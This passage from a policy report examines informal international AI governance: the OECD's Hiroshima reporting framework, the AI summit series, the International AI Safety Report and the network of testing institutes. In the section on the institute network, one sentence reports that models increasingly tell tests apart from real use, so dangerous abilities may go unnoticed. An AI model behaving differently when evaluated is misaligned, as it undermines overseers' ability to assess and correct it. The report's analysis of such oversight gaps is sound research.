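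The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions under seven themes: risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, content provenance, safety research, and the wider public interest. Organisations answered in their own words, with no page limit. Version 2.0 mixes tick-boxes with free text and has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers.

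According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company next attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD Secretariat then checks that the company comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. The Secretariat may ask for supporting information that it will not publish, but it does not assess whether the answers are true.

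The OECD publishes each report in full under the company's name. A company that has also committed to the code goes on a public list, the "HAIP Brand", which the OECD describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD dates Anthropic's first report 15 April 2025. It published the company's second report on 2 October 2026, along with 30 others.

The OECD may take an organisation off the brand list on any of four grounds:

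- it turns out not to come from an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has not reported for more than a year;
- it ignores a request for further information;
- it has given false information or acted out of line with its report.

Only the last ground concerns a company's conduct, and the rules do not specify who would investigate. Since the Secretariat doesn't verify substance, a journalist, a court or a former employee would probably have to find the discrepancy first.

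A company that never files faces no penalty. It misses the listing and whatever goodwill the listing brings.

### Who has filed

| Stage | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Pilot, July to September 2024 | 20, from 10 countries |
| First reports, April 2025 | 19 |
| All reports under the first version, by May 2026 | 25 |
| Pledges to use version 2.0, May 2026 | more than 50 |
| Version 2.0 reports filed June to September 2026 | 31 |
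| Version 2.0 reports published by the end of November 2026 | 35 |

When it launched version 2.0, the OECD (2026) encouraged organisations to file by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis. It has not said how many did. It received 31 reports between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. Sixteen of these are labelled as second-quarter reports, which suggests that they arrived by the end of June. At most 31 therefore met the deadline, and probably at least 16. The OECD has since said that the analysis will include reports submitted up to 15 January 2027.

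The OECD named about 55 organisations that had promised a report under version 2.0, but only about 20 of them were on its list of published reports by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those missing.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have filed twice, and Google almost certainly has too. Amazon filed once, in October 2025. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have never filed, although Meta and Mistral AI sat on the task force of 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire. Developers based in China are not eligible to file, because China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI and has not adhered to the OECD's Principles.

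Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had not filed again by the end of November 2026, more than a year after their first reports, which shows that many organisations treated reporting as a one-off. Their old reports are still available, but this doesn't show that the OECD has neglected the annual rule, which applies to the brand list and not the archive.

Newcomers made up for these losses, accounting for 15 of the 31 organisations in the first batch under version 2.0. Nine of the 15 are French, including the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt, whereas no French organisation had filed in 2025. The French presidency and the simpler form probably both helped. The group of reporters is now broader, but it does not give a more complete picture of the companies that build the most capable models.

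### What the reports contain

In *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), the OECD analysed the first 20 reports. It found that larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and used more advanced methods to test for them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Companies with consumer products tended to publish documentation about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed this information through contracts. Watermarks and similar tools remained uncommon outside the larger firms.

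All of these findings come from what companies wrote about themselves. They show that companies commonly claim to do red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but not how well any company does it.

The reports were also hard to compare, as the OECD conceded in *G7 AI transparency reporting*, its summary of the findings. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributed the wide variation partly to the unstructured form. The fullest independent study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The researchers read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models.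 Some wrote as developers and others as users of someone else's AI.

Their findings on candour are more worrying. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Some leading model developers, which have the most staff for such work, relied on links to their own policy documents and were vague about how they apply them. Bogen and colleagues blame the questions as well as the companies. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully while revealing very little.

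Google, Microsoft and Amazon all fund Brookings, and one of the study's co-authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. Given these ties, one would, if anything, expect a kinder assessment.

Many of the people who wrote the reports were unsure what the OECD wanted. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, seven of them Japanese companies and four American. Interviewees found some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. Some wrote for the G7 and the OECD, others for regulators, business customers or the general public. Many also said the process benefited their own organisations, because preparing the answers made departments coordinate with each other.

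Their interviews also exposed a conflict over comparing companies' reports that better questions would not resolve. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected strongly. The OECD reported the same resistance, because rankings could penalise honesty. The worry is reasonable, since nobody checks the answers and a company that admits a weakness may look worse than one that hides it. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong practices gains little from filing if outsiders can't distinguish it from its rivals. Independent checks would ease both problems, but the framework has none, and Ema and colleagues suggest leaving audits to a separate scheme.

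Version 2.0 makes answers easier to count. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, looked at AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some autonomy. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of these reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, and not just the model. These figures are more informative than most of what came out of the first round, and they identify a gap that governments could ask about, although they still rely on companies' own accounts of what they do.

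Another weakness is that companies choose what to report and can leave risks out. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, describe the Hiroshima framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes unlisted developers, and the study did not test the Hiroshima reports themselves. It still supports the recommendation that companies should have to state which risks they face and which safeguard addresses each one.

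### The Friends Group

Japan launched the Friends Group in May 2024, when Italy held the G7 presidency. It is a voluntary group of governments that support "the spirit" of the process. It had about 49 member countries and regions when prime minister Fumio Kishida announced it at an OECD ministerial meeting, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By March 2026 it had 66 members, and a parallel Partners Community of companies and international organisations had grown to 38, from 16 in February 2025.

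Joining requires little of a government, and many members take a limited part. Thirty-four of the 66 members attended the group's second in-person meeting, held in a Tokyo hotel on 15 and 16 March 2026, and nine countries sent ministers, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Japan hosted the meeting with the OECD and the World Bank.

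The meeting produced an action plan for the year. In it, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) lists voluntary projects and the members that will lead them:

- workshops on the OECD Principles and the reporting framework, led by the OECD, Japan and Thailand;
- a comparison of the Hiroshima code with the guidance of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, led by Singapore and Japan;
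- AI courses for Friends Group members, led by the World Bank and Japan;
- a workshop by the European non-profit SaferAI on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced systems;
- a working paper by Fayston Preparatory School, a South Korean school that also files reports under the framework.

The plan has no common budget or staff. Each project depends on the organisation that offered it, and Japan's communications ministry keeps the membership list, runs the website and organises the meetings. Some of the plan's entries add little. Anthropic's entry describes information it already publishes, and the entry from Autodesk, an American design-software company, is mostly a list of past achievements.

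Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries whose companies could not file under the reporting framework because the countries met none of the eligibility conditions. They include Indonesia, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Three other members, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, may qualify through the European Union. So Japan was inviting governments to support the process while the OECD's rules kept their companies out of its main activity. Two of the 13, Brunei and Vietnam, signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026.

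### Is a voluntary system worth having?

The first argument for this design is speed. G7 leaders issued the code five months after their summit, and no parliament had to ratify it. The OECD revised the questionnaire within 16 months of launching it and added questions on AI agents. *From black box AI to operational AI transparency*, an article on the OECD's website, argues that voluntary schemes can be "agile and adaptive" in a way that legal duties cannot. It compares the framework to ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, and to other internet bodies. But ICANN is a corporation with its own employees and income, so the comparison partly weakens the case for borrowed staff.

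Companies value the voluntary basis for a different reason. Business at OECD, which represents employers at the OECD, welcomed a common format for sharing information "at the discretion of individual organizations" in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025). A stricter system might well have attracted fewer companies. But the current one requires very little, and two major developers, Meta and xAI, have still stayed out.

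The common format may turn out to be the most useful part. In June 2026 a French non-profit, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions relate to EU requirements and that 58% of those, or a little under half of the questionnaire, align strongly or partially. A company that already complies with EU law can reuse much of its evidence and make public some of what it would otherwise show only to regulators.

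CAIDP, a member of the Partners Community, told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not provide enough legal clarity to protect human rights, and asked for enforceable rules. That is a fair criticism of relying on the code alone, but the framework looks more defensible as a supplement to law. It gives customers and researchers a free public record in one place, and for companies outside the EU it may be the only such record. Its weakness is verification, because the OECD has long reviewed governments' policies but has no mandate to review these companies.

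### The checklist applied

The table shows what the Hiroshima process has of its own and who supplies the rest.

| Test | The process itself | Who fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty in force | No. It rests on statements by leaders and ministers. | Nobody |
| Legal personality | No | The OECD, for the reporting framework |
| Its own staff | No | The OECD Secretariat, Japanese ministries and each presidency's officials |
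| Compulsory dues | No | The OECD's budget, and governments and partners that pay for their own activities |
| A seat under a host-country agreement | No | The OECD in Paris, for the reporting framework |
| A continuing task between meetings | Yes. Reports arrive, and the OECD publishes and analyses them. | Not needed |

The Hiroshima process passes one of the six tests, as GPAI did before its merger. Its reporting framework has nevertheless survived Canada's shift in focus to AI adoption, because OECD officials kept working on it and GPAI's members had made it part of their own programme. A change of G7 presidency therefore threatens the framework less than the G7's lack of permanent institutions would suggest.

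The OECD can't supply political pressure. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027, the same month the OECD stops accepting reports for its next analysis. The OECD can complete that analysis whatever the US government's priorities are, but it can't make Meta or xAI submit reports.

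## What did the Bletchley Declaration leave behind?

The Bletchley Declaration created no institution, but the first AI summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, started two things that still exist. These are the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on the most capable AI systems, and a set of government institutes that test such systems and now cooperate through a ten-member network. Unlike GPAI and the Hiroshima reporting framework, neither relies on the OECD for staff. National governments employ most of the people who run them, and the British government has the largest role in both.

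### What the governments agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. Twelve of the 28 are outside the OECD, including China, India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The text is soft law. In it, the governments "affirm", "welcome" and "resolve", and it has no clause on ratification or entry into force.

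Most of the declaration concerns "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The governments agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Getting both China and the United States to accept that language was probably the summit's main diplomatic achievement.

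The declaration's agenda already left the capacity to act on AI risks to individual countries. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each would develop its own policies, with tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability". These policies could differ with national circumstances.

The governments were cautious about institutions in the Bletchley Declaration. It uses the phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" four times, and those initiatives include future summits. The governments resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety, but did not settle who would run or fund it. In the last sentence, they said they looked forward to "meeting again in 2024" but named no host.

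Two other documents from the summit's second day had more practical effect. In one, the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report. The other, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records a meeting where ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta discussed how governments and developers could work together on testing.

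China was not part of this smaller meeting. Nine of the meeting's eleven government participants later joined the institute network, along with Kenya. The other two, Germany and Italy, are represented in the network only through the EU. China has therefore taken part in the scientific report from the start but not in the joint testing.

### How each host changed the subject

| Summit | Emphasis | Who endorsed the main text | What it created or promised |
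|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | A scientific report; the UK launched its own institute |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10 countries and the EU | Cooperation between safety institutes; company commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Action": public-interest AI, work, sustainability | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US and the UK | Current AI, a foundation |
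| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact": access, growth and development | 89 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Voluntary initiatives |
| Geneva, June 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Not yet held | Not yet known |

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul summit. The same ten countries and the EU that had met on testing at Bletchley issued the leaders' declaration. Twenty-seven countries and the EU, but not China, supported a wider ministerial statement. The leaders also agreed a statement of intent on cooperation between their safety institutes. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised that by the Paris summit they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

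That promise is the best evidence that regular summits can achieve something without a permanent staff. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) argues that holding summits regularly turned early discussions into firm commitments, because each meeting gave companies a deadline. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the latest International AI Safety Report. But the companies write the frameworks themselves, and most of the commitments remain voluntary.

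At the Paris summit, fifteen months after Bletchley, France widened the agenda to jobs, culture and the environment. China and India endorsed the summit's main statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States refused, as did the United Kingdom, which had founded the summit series. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American delegation warned against excessive regulation.

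The Paris summit did produce a new body, Current AI, a foundation that supports AI projects in the public interest. It started with USD 400 million in commitments from governments, philanthropies and companies. It does not prepare summits or follow up on what governments promise at them.

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised the declaration around seven "Chakras", or pillars, including human capital, wider access to AI and energy efficiency. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reported that the text sets out voluntary principles. The declaration also promotes several initiatives, including a Trusted AI Commons. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the United States and China endorsed it. The United Kingdom also endorsed it.

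Reports differ on the number of endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration, but most of the figures can be reconciled. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the first total of 88 consisted of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations appear to be the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency, since The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) lists both as endorsers. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the IT ministry's official count to 91, as Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported.

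That makes 89 countries and two organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) also gives 89 countries, but lists the EU without IFAD. The "88 countries" in headlines included the two organisations. Only The Pioneer's headline figure of 81 doesn't fit, and the article itself quotes the official 88.

Support for the main text roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while its subject moved from catastrophic risk to access and growth. The two trends are probably connected, because a country without its own AI developers has more to gain from a text about access to computing than from one about testing frontier models, and a text with few demands is easy to endorse.

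Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names prosperity for all and the trustworthy and safe use of AI as the two priorities, so safety is again part of the theme. The government chose Fabiola Gianotti to lead the preparations. She used to run CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which is a treaty-based organisation. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, and Japan has shown interest in hosting a later one.

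### A series without an office

Each host pays for its own summit. The Bletchley summit cost the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) £27.7 million, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The Swiss government expects the main event in Geneva to cost about CHF 6 million. The two figures may not cover the same things.

The British sum, about EUR 32 million at the exchange rate of the time, would have funded GPAI's old secretariat for about twenty years. Governments had money for international work on AI but were more willing to spend it on an event they controlled than on a secretariat.

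Observers disagree about how settled the summit series has become. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a shift from ad hoc gatherings to "a more structured, recurring process". *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier memo, found that the summits still had informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. The second description is more accurate. Governments now know the hosts through 2028, which is an improvement, but each host still has to assemble its own team and choose its own subject.

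The original memo had proposed a modest remedy in which a small core team would stay on from one summit to the next, and the previous, current and next hosts would coordinate as a "troika". It also proposed splitting the meetings into two tracks. In one, about sixteen governments with advanced AI capabilities, including China, would negotiate on the most powerful systems. In the other, a much larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest.

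*The Future of the AI Summit Series* also recognises the drawback of this plan. Heads of government lend their prestige to a summit partly because they can shape it, and fixed rules would limit that freedom. Two of the memo's contributors, Yoshua Bengio and Benjamin Prud'homme, also work on the International AI Safety Report, which has relied on the summits for its mandate and audience, so they have a direct interest in continuity. But they and their co-authors wanted to avoid a "full-blown bureaucracy", so even the series' supporters were asking for much less than a treaty-based organisation.

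### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the report's mandate, which was to summarise existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI and identify priorities for further work, without recommending policies. The UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report and committed to setting up its secretariat. Mexico supported the report, although it is not among the countries listed in the declaration.

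An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

More than 30 people write the report, and over 100 experts contribute. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider the comments but have full discretion over the content.

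The UK government has cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration for the AI report. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, a slow process that makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The AI report needs no such approval, so no government can delay it, but none has accepted its conclusions either.

Most of the Bletchley coalition still takes part in the expert panel. For the 2026 edition of the report, 29 countries nominated members, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 29 are Mexico, New Zealand and every country on the original Bletchley list, including China, except the United States. The British government had still listed the United States among the countries behind the report in January 2025. A year later the report was published without a US nominee, but American companies and academics still took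 part as reviewers and writers.

The report lists nine secretariat members at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The British Crown owns the copyright, and questions about the report go to a British government email address. Anyone may reuse the text under an open licence.

The UK never meant to provide the secretariat permanently. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* committed the UK to providing it "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". By then, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had identified three candidates, none of them ideal. It considered the network of AI safety institutes the natural successor, but the network's future was uncertain. The OECD had experience with similar work but a restricted membership. The International Science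 Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was less tied to geopolitical rivalries.

More than a year after the British promise, the second edition still came from the same two places. Meanwhile, the UN had set up a scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs. His team narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's work. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio's two roles may help prevent duplication, but they also mean that two supposedly separate assessments depend heavily on one person.

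### The institute network

The second lasting product, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, took longer to form. Leaders at Seoul agreed in May 2024 that their safety institutes should cooperate, and officials met in San Francisco that November to launch the network. Its founding mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

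The statement calls the network "a forum" and gives it four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common practices for testing, including joint exercises;
- shared approaches to interpreting test results;
- the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

The commitments are loose. Members "plan" and "intend" to do these things, in line with their own mandates, and would share results "as appropriate". The document creates no joint budget or secretariat.

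Joint testing began at once with a pilot exercise in November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Later exercises covered performance in several languages and the behaviour of AI agents. The exercises were mostly meant to compare methods. Two institutes can run what they believe is the same test and get different scores because they worded an instruction differently or set different limits on answer length. Until they remove such differences, one government can't safely rely on another's results.

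In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the group's evolving priorities, and announced that the UK would become Network Coordinator. The members dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had done with theirs earlier that year. All ten members stayed, including the United States, and a narrower technical identity may have made that easier.

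A coordinator is less than a secretariat because one member's staff organise the group on top of their national duties, and their employer can reassign them. The members still presented their first joint guidance at a 2026 meeting in Seoul. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance, which covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

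The network took about twenty months to agree on this useful but basic material. Testing is also getting harder. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Agreed methods will therefore need regular revision, which is a job for permanent staff.

### The capacity is national

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of DSIT and had a budget of about £66 million for 2025–26 and more than 100 technical staff. Developers give it access to their models by agreement, sometimes before release, and no British law requires them to.

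The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025. Congress allowed up to USD 10 million for it in 2024, less than an eighth of the British institute's budget a year later. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

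Funding is a poor measure of influence here because the American government has authority over the companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could have its capabilities assessed. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. The British institute can find a problem in an American model and tell the developer, but it has no comparable power to delay the release.

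In June 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the British government had assessed the merits of an international AI safety agency with headquarters in the UK. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the technology minister Feryal Clark replied on 1 July that the UK was committed to international cooperation, then described the work of its own institute.

### Division of labour or dependence?

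One can defend this arrangement as a sensible division of labour. Testing frontier models takes scarce specialists, secure computers and sometimes classified knowledge about weapons, and it would be wasteful for ninety governments each to assemble all of that. The smaller institutes have found work that suits them, and everyone can read the results for free. Singapore's has written on how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone, Canada's on what evaluators should disclose, and France's on what to prioritise when time and money are short.

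National institutes have also proved more durable than expected. The British one survived a change of government in 2024, and the American one survived a change of administration in 2025, though both got new names and different priorities.

The first objection is the network's narrow membership. It covers only 35 countries even if every EU member state is counted, so at least 54 of the 89 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration are not represented. Kenya is the only African member, and no member is from Latin America or South Asia. India has hosted a summit but does not belong to the network. The Velasco memo warned in 2025 that if the summits relied heavily on the institutes, China and other outsiders might feel excluded and lose interest.

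Outsiders also have no right to test results, and members share them only when they choose to. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but it would withhold sensitive details of tests on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. That is prudent because such details could help an attacker, but they also concern some of the risks that a government without an institute would most want to understand.

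Both views are right, but about different things. The division of labour works for methods and general knowledge. A regulator in Peru, which endorsed the New Delhi text, can download and use the network's guidance and the International AI Safety Report. But for findings about a particular model, and for decisions about its release, Peru depends on what the American and British governments and the developers choose to publish.

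Reliance on Britain is also a weakness. The UK AI Security Institute houses most of the report's secretariat and coordinates the network, so a single budget cut in London could damage both. By contrast, the report still came out after the United States stopped nominating an expert to its panel.

### The six tests

| Test | AI summit series | International AI Safety Report | Institute network |
|---|---|---|---|
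| Founding treaty in force | No | No | No |
| Legal personality | None evident | None evident. The British Crown owns the copyright. | None evident |
| Its own staff | No. Each host supplies a team. | No. The UK institute and Mila employ the secretariat. | No. The members' staff do the work. |
| Compulsory dues | No. Each host pays for its summit. | No | No |
| A seat under a host-country agreement | No. The venue changes each time. | No | No |
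| A continuing task between meetings | Only in part. The next host prepares its own summit. | Yes | Yes |

The summit series has the weakest result of any effort considered so far, because nobody is responsible for checking between summits whether governments kept the promises they made at the last one. Like GPAI and the Hiroshima process, the report and the network have continuing work, but they lack the support of the OECD's assessed contributions. They rely mainly on a British government institute, and no international agreement obliges the UK to keep funding it.

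## Why did governments choose informal arrangements?

Governments were already setting up many informal bodies before they turned to AI. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count 27 informal intergovernmental organisations in 1990 and more than 140 by the time they wrote, while treaty-based organisations rose only from 320 to 340. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, counted differently and found 179 informal bodies in 2005, about a third of all active intergovernmental organisations. By 2018, it would have been unusual for governments to create a new treaty-based organisation for AI.

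Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, define an informal organisation as one whose member states share a non-binding expectation about its purpose, meet regularly and have no independent secretariat. Their list of 29 examples includes the G7 and the Financial Action Task Force, which works from the OECD's headquarters.

GPAI fitted that definition until 2024. It now looks more like a working group that sits inside a formal organisation and uses its rules. The AI summits are closer to what Vabulas and Snidal call a conference series, with invited guests and borrowed staff.

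The research and the public record suggest five reasons governments might have preferred informal arrangements for AI. All five could be true at once, but some fit the facts much better than others.

### The cost of ratification

In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify a treaty. A government that expects to lose such a vote can still cooperate through a body that doesn't require one.

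Trade policy is the classic example. After the Second World War, governments negotiated a charter for an International Trade Organization. According to Roger, interest groups in the United States opposed it, and after Congress changed in 1948, American officials built up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) instead. The GATT had binding trade rules but no ratified charter for an organisation to run them. It relied on a borrowed secretariat for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

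Roger tested the idea on 90 organisations that 25 OECD countries created between 1950 and 2005. He measured how many political actors in each country could block a change of policy, and gave larger economies more weight. When these constraints were one standard deviation higher, a new organisation was about 13 percentage points more likely to be informal. The result is a correlation from a small sample, but the sample covers mostly the same countries that founded GPAI and make up the G7.

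In AI, avoiding ratification saved time. The G7 could not have produced a treaty in the five months it took to issue the Hiroshima code. But ratification doesn't explain why the United States refused to join GPAI in 2019, because Canada and France were not asking for a treaty and, as WIRED (2020) noted, the new body's advice would not have been legally binding.

Ratification may still have mattered earlier, if officials left a treaty out of their first drafts because they knew it would be hard to ratify. This is plausible, but the documents would contain little evidence of it.

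Roger's strongest predictor fits AI poorly. He argues that independent agencies, such as central banks and financial regulators, prefer informal bodies because they keep politicians out of the agencies' work. Elected leaders should prefer treaties, which bring prestige and are harder for a successor to undo. Yet the informal GPAI, Hiroshima process and summits were all launched by presidents and prime ministers. Only the network of testing institutes resembles Roger's pattern, and several of those belong to ministries rather than being independent.

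### A technology that keeps changing

Governments can revise an informal text without reopening a treaty. When they don't know how a technology will develop, or how other governments will react to it, they may prefer commitments they can correct easily. Vabulas and Snidal describe this flexibility as one of the main advantages of informal bodies.

Some evidence from AI supports this. The OECD had to rewrite its definition of an AI system four years after adopting it, and replaced the Hiroshima questionnaire after 16 months. A treaty drafted in 2019 might well have omitted general-purpose chatbots.

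But in Roger's study, neither uncertainty nor the need for a fast response predicted informality. He measured uncertainty crudely, by coding whole subjects, such as trade or the environment, as uncertain or not. His finding on uncertainty is therefore only weak evidence against the argument.

A stronger objection to this argument is that uncertainty is a good reason to keep detailed technical limits out of a treaty, but a much weaker reason to avoid a treaty that only creates an office, a budget and a procedure for revising standards. The OECD has worked under the same convention since 1961 and still revised its AI texts twice within seven months. Permanent staff may even be more useful when the subject changes quickly, because someone has to keep track of the changes.

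### Control and a way out

An independent secretariat can develop its own views and priorities. Governments that share a problem but distrust such a body can meet regularly without delegating power to a secretariat. *Organization without delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) describes this arrangement.

The AI bodies fit this explanation closely. A GPAI member could leave by sending a letter. Each summit's host picks its subject, and the institutes "plan" and "intend" to work together. The United States stopped nominating an expert for the International AI Safety Report without having to withdraw from anything.

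Competition between the United States and China may have made governments more cautious about creating a standing institution. *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) argues that informal bodies let states bargain while the balance of power is changing, without fixing the outcome in a permanent institution. A government that expects to be stronger in ten years, or is unsure whether it will be, has reason to delay agreeing on voting shares.

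Informal bodies are poor at monitoring and enforcement. Vabulas and Snidal adopt an argument Snidal had made earlier with Kenneth Abbott, that soft law works best when states gain little by cheating and their cheating does little damage. Consistent with this, a typical increase in the scope for cheating made an informal body about 15 percentage points less likely in Roger's data.

By that standard, GPAI's form suited its work, because nobody can cheat much on a shared research project. The Hiroshima code is a worse match because companies can gain by overstating their safety work, and nobody checks their reports.

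Easy exit is also a smaller advantage than it appears, at least for the United States. In January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, listed in the White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). They include treaty-based organisations, such as the International Renewable Energy Agency, and looser groups, such as the Freedom Online Coalition. Treaties did not keep the United States in, but a treaty can still legally oblige the remaining members to fund the organisation.

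### The organisations already in place

Existing organisations can make a new one look wasteful. In 2020 Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, told WIRED that GPAI looked set to duplicate the OECD's work. France and Canada answered that the OECD would partly support GPAI, whose work would complement the OECD's other AI programmes.

*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) describes how countries become interested in a problem at different times. The early ones build partial institutions that suit them, then resist major changes because reorganising takes considerable effort and the existing arrangement works well enough.

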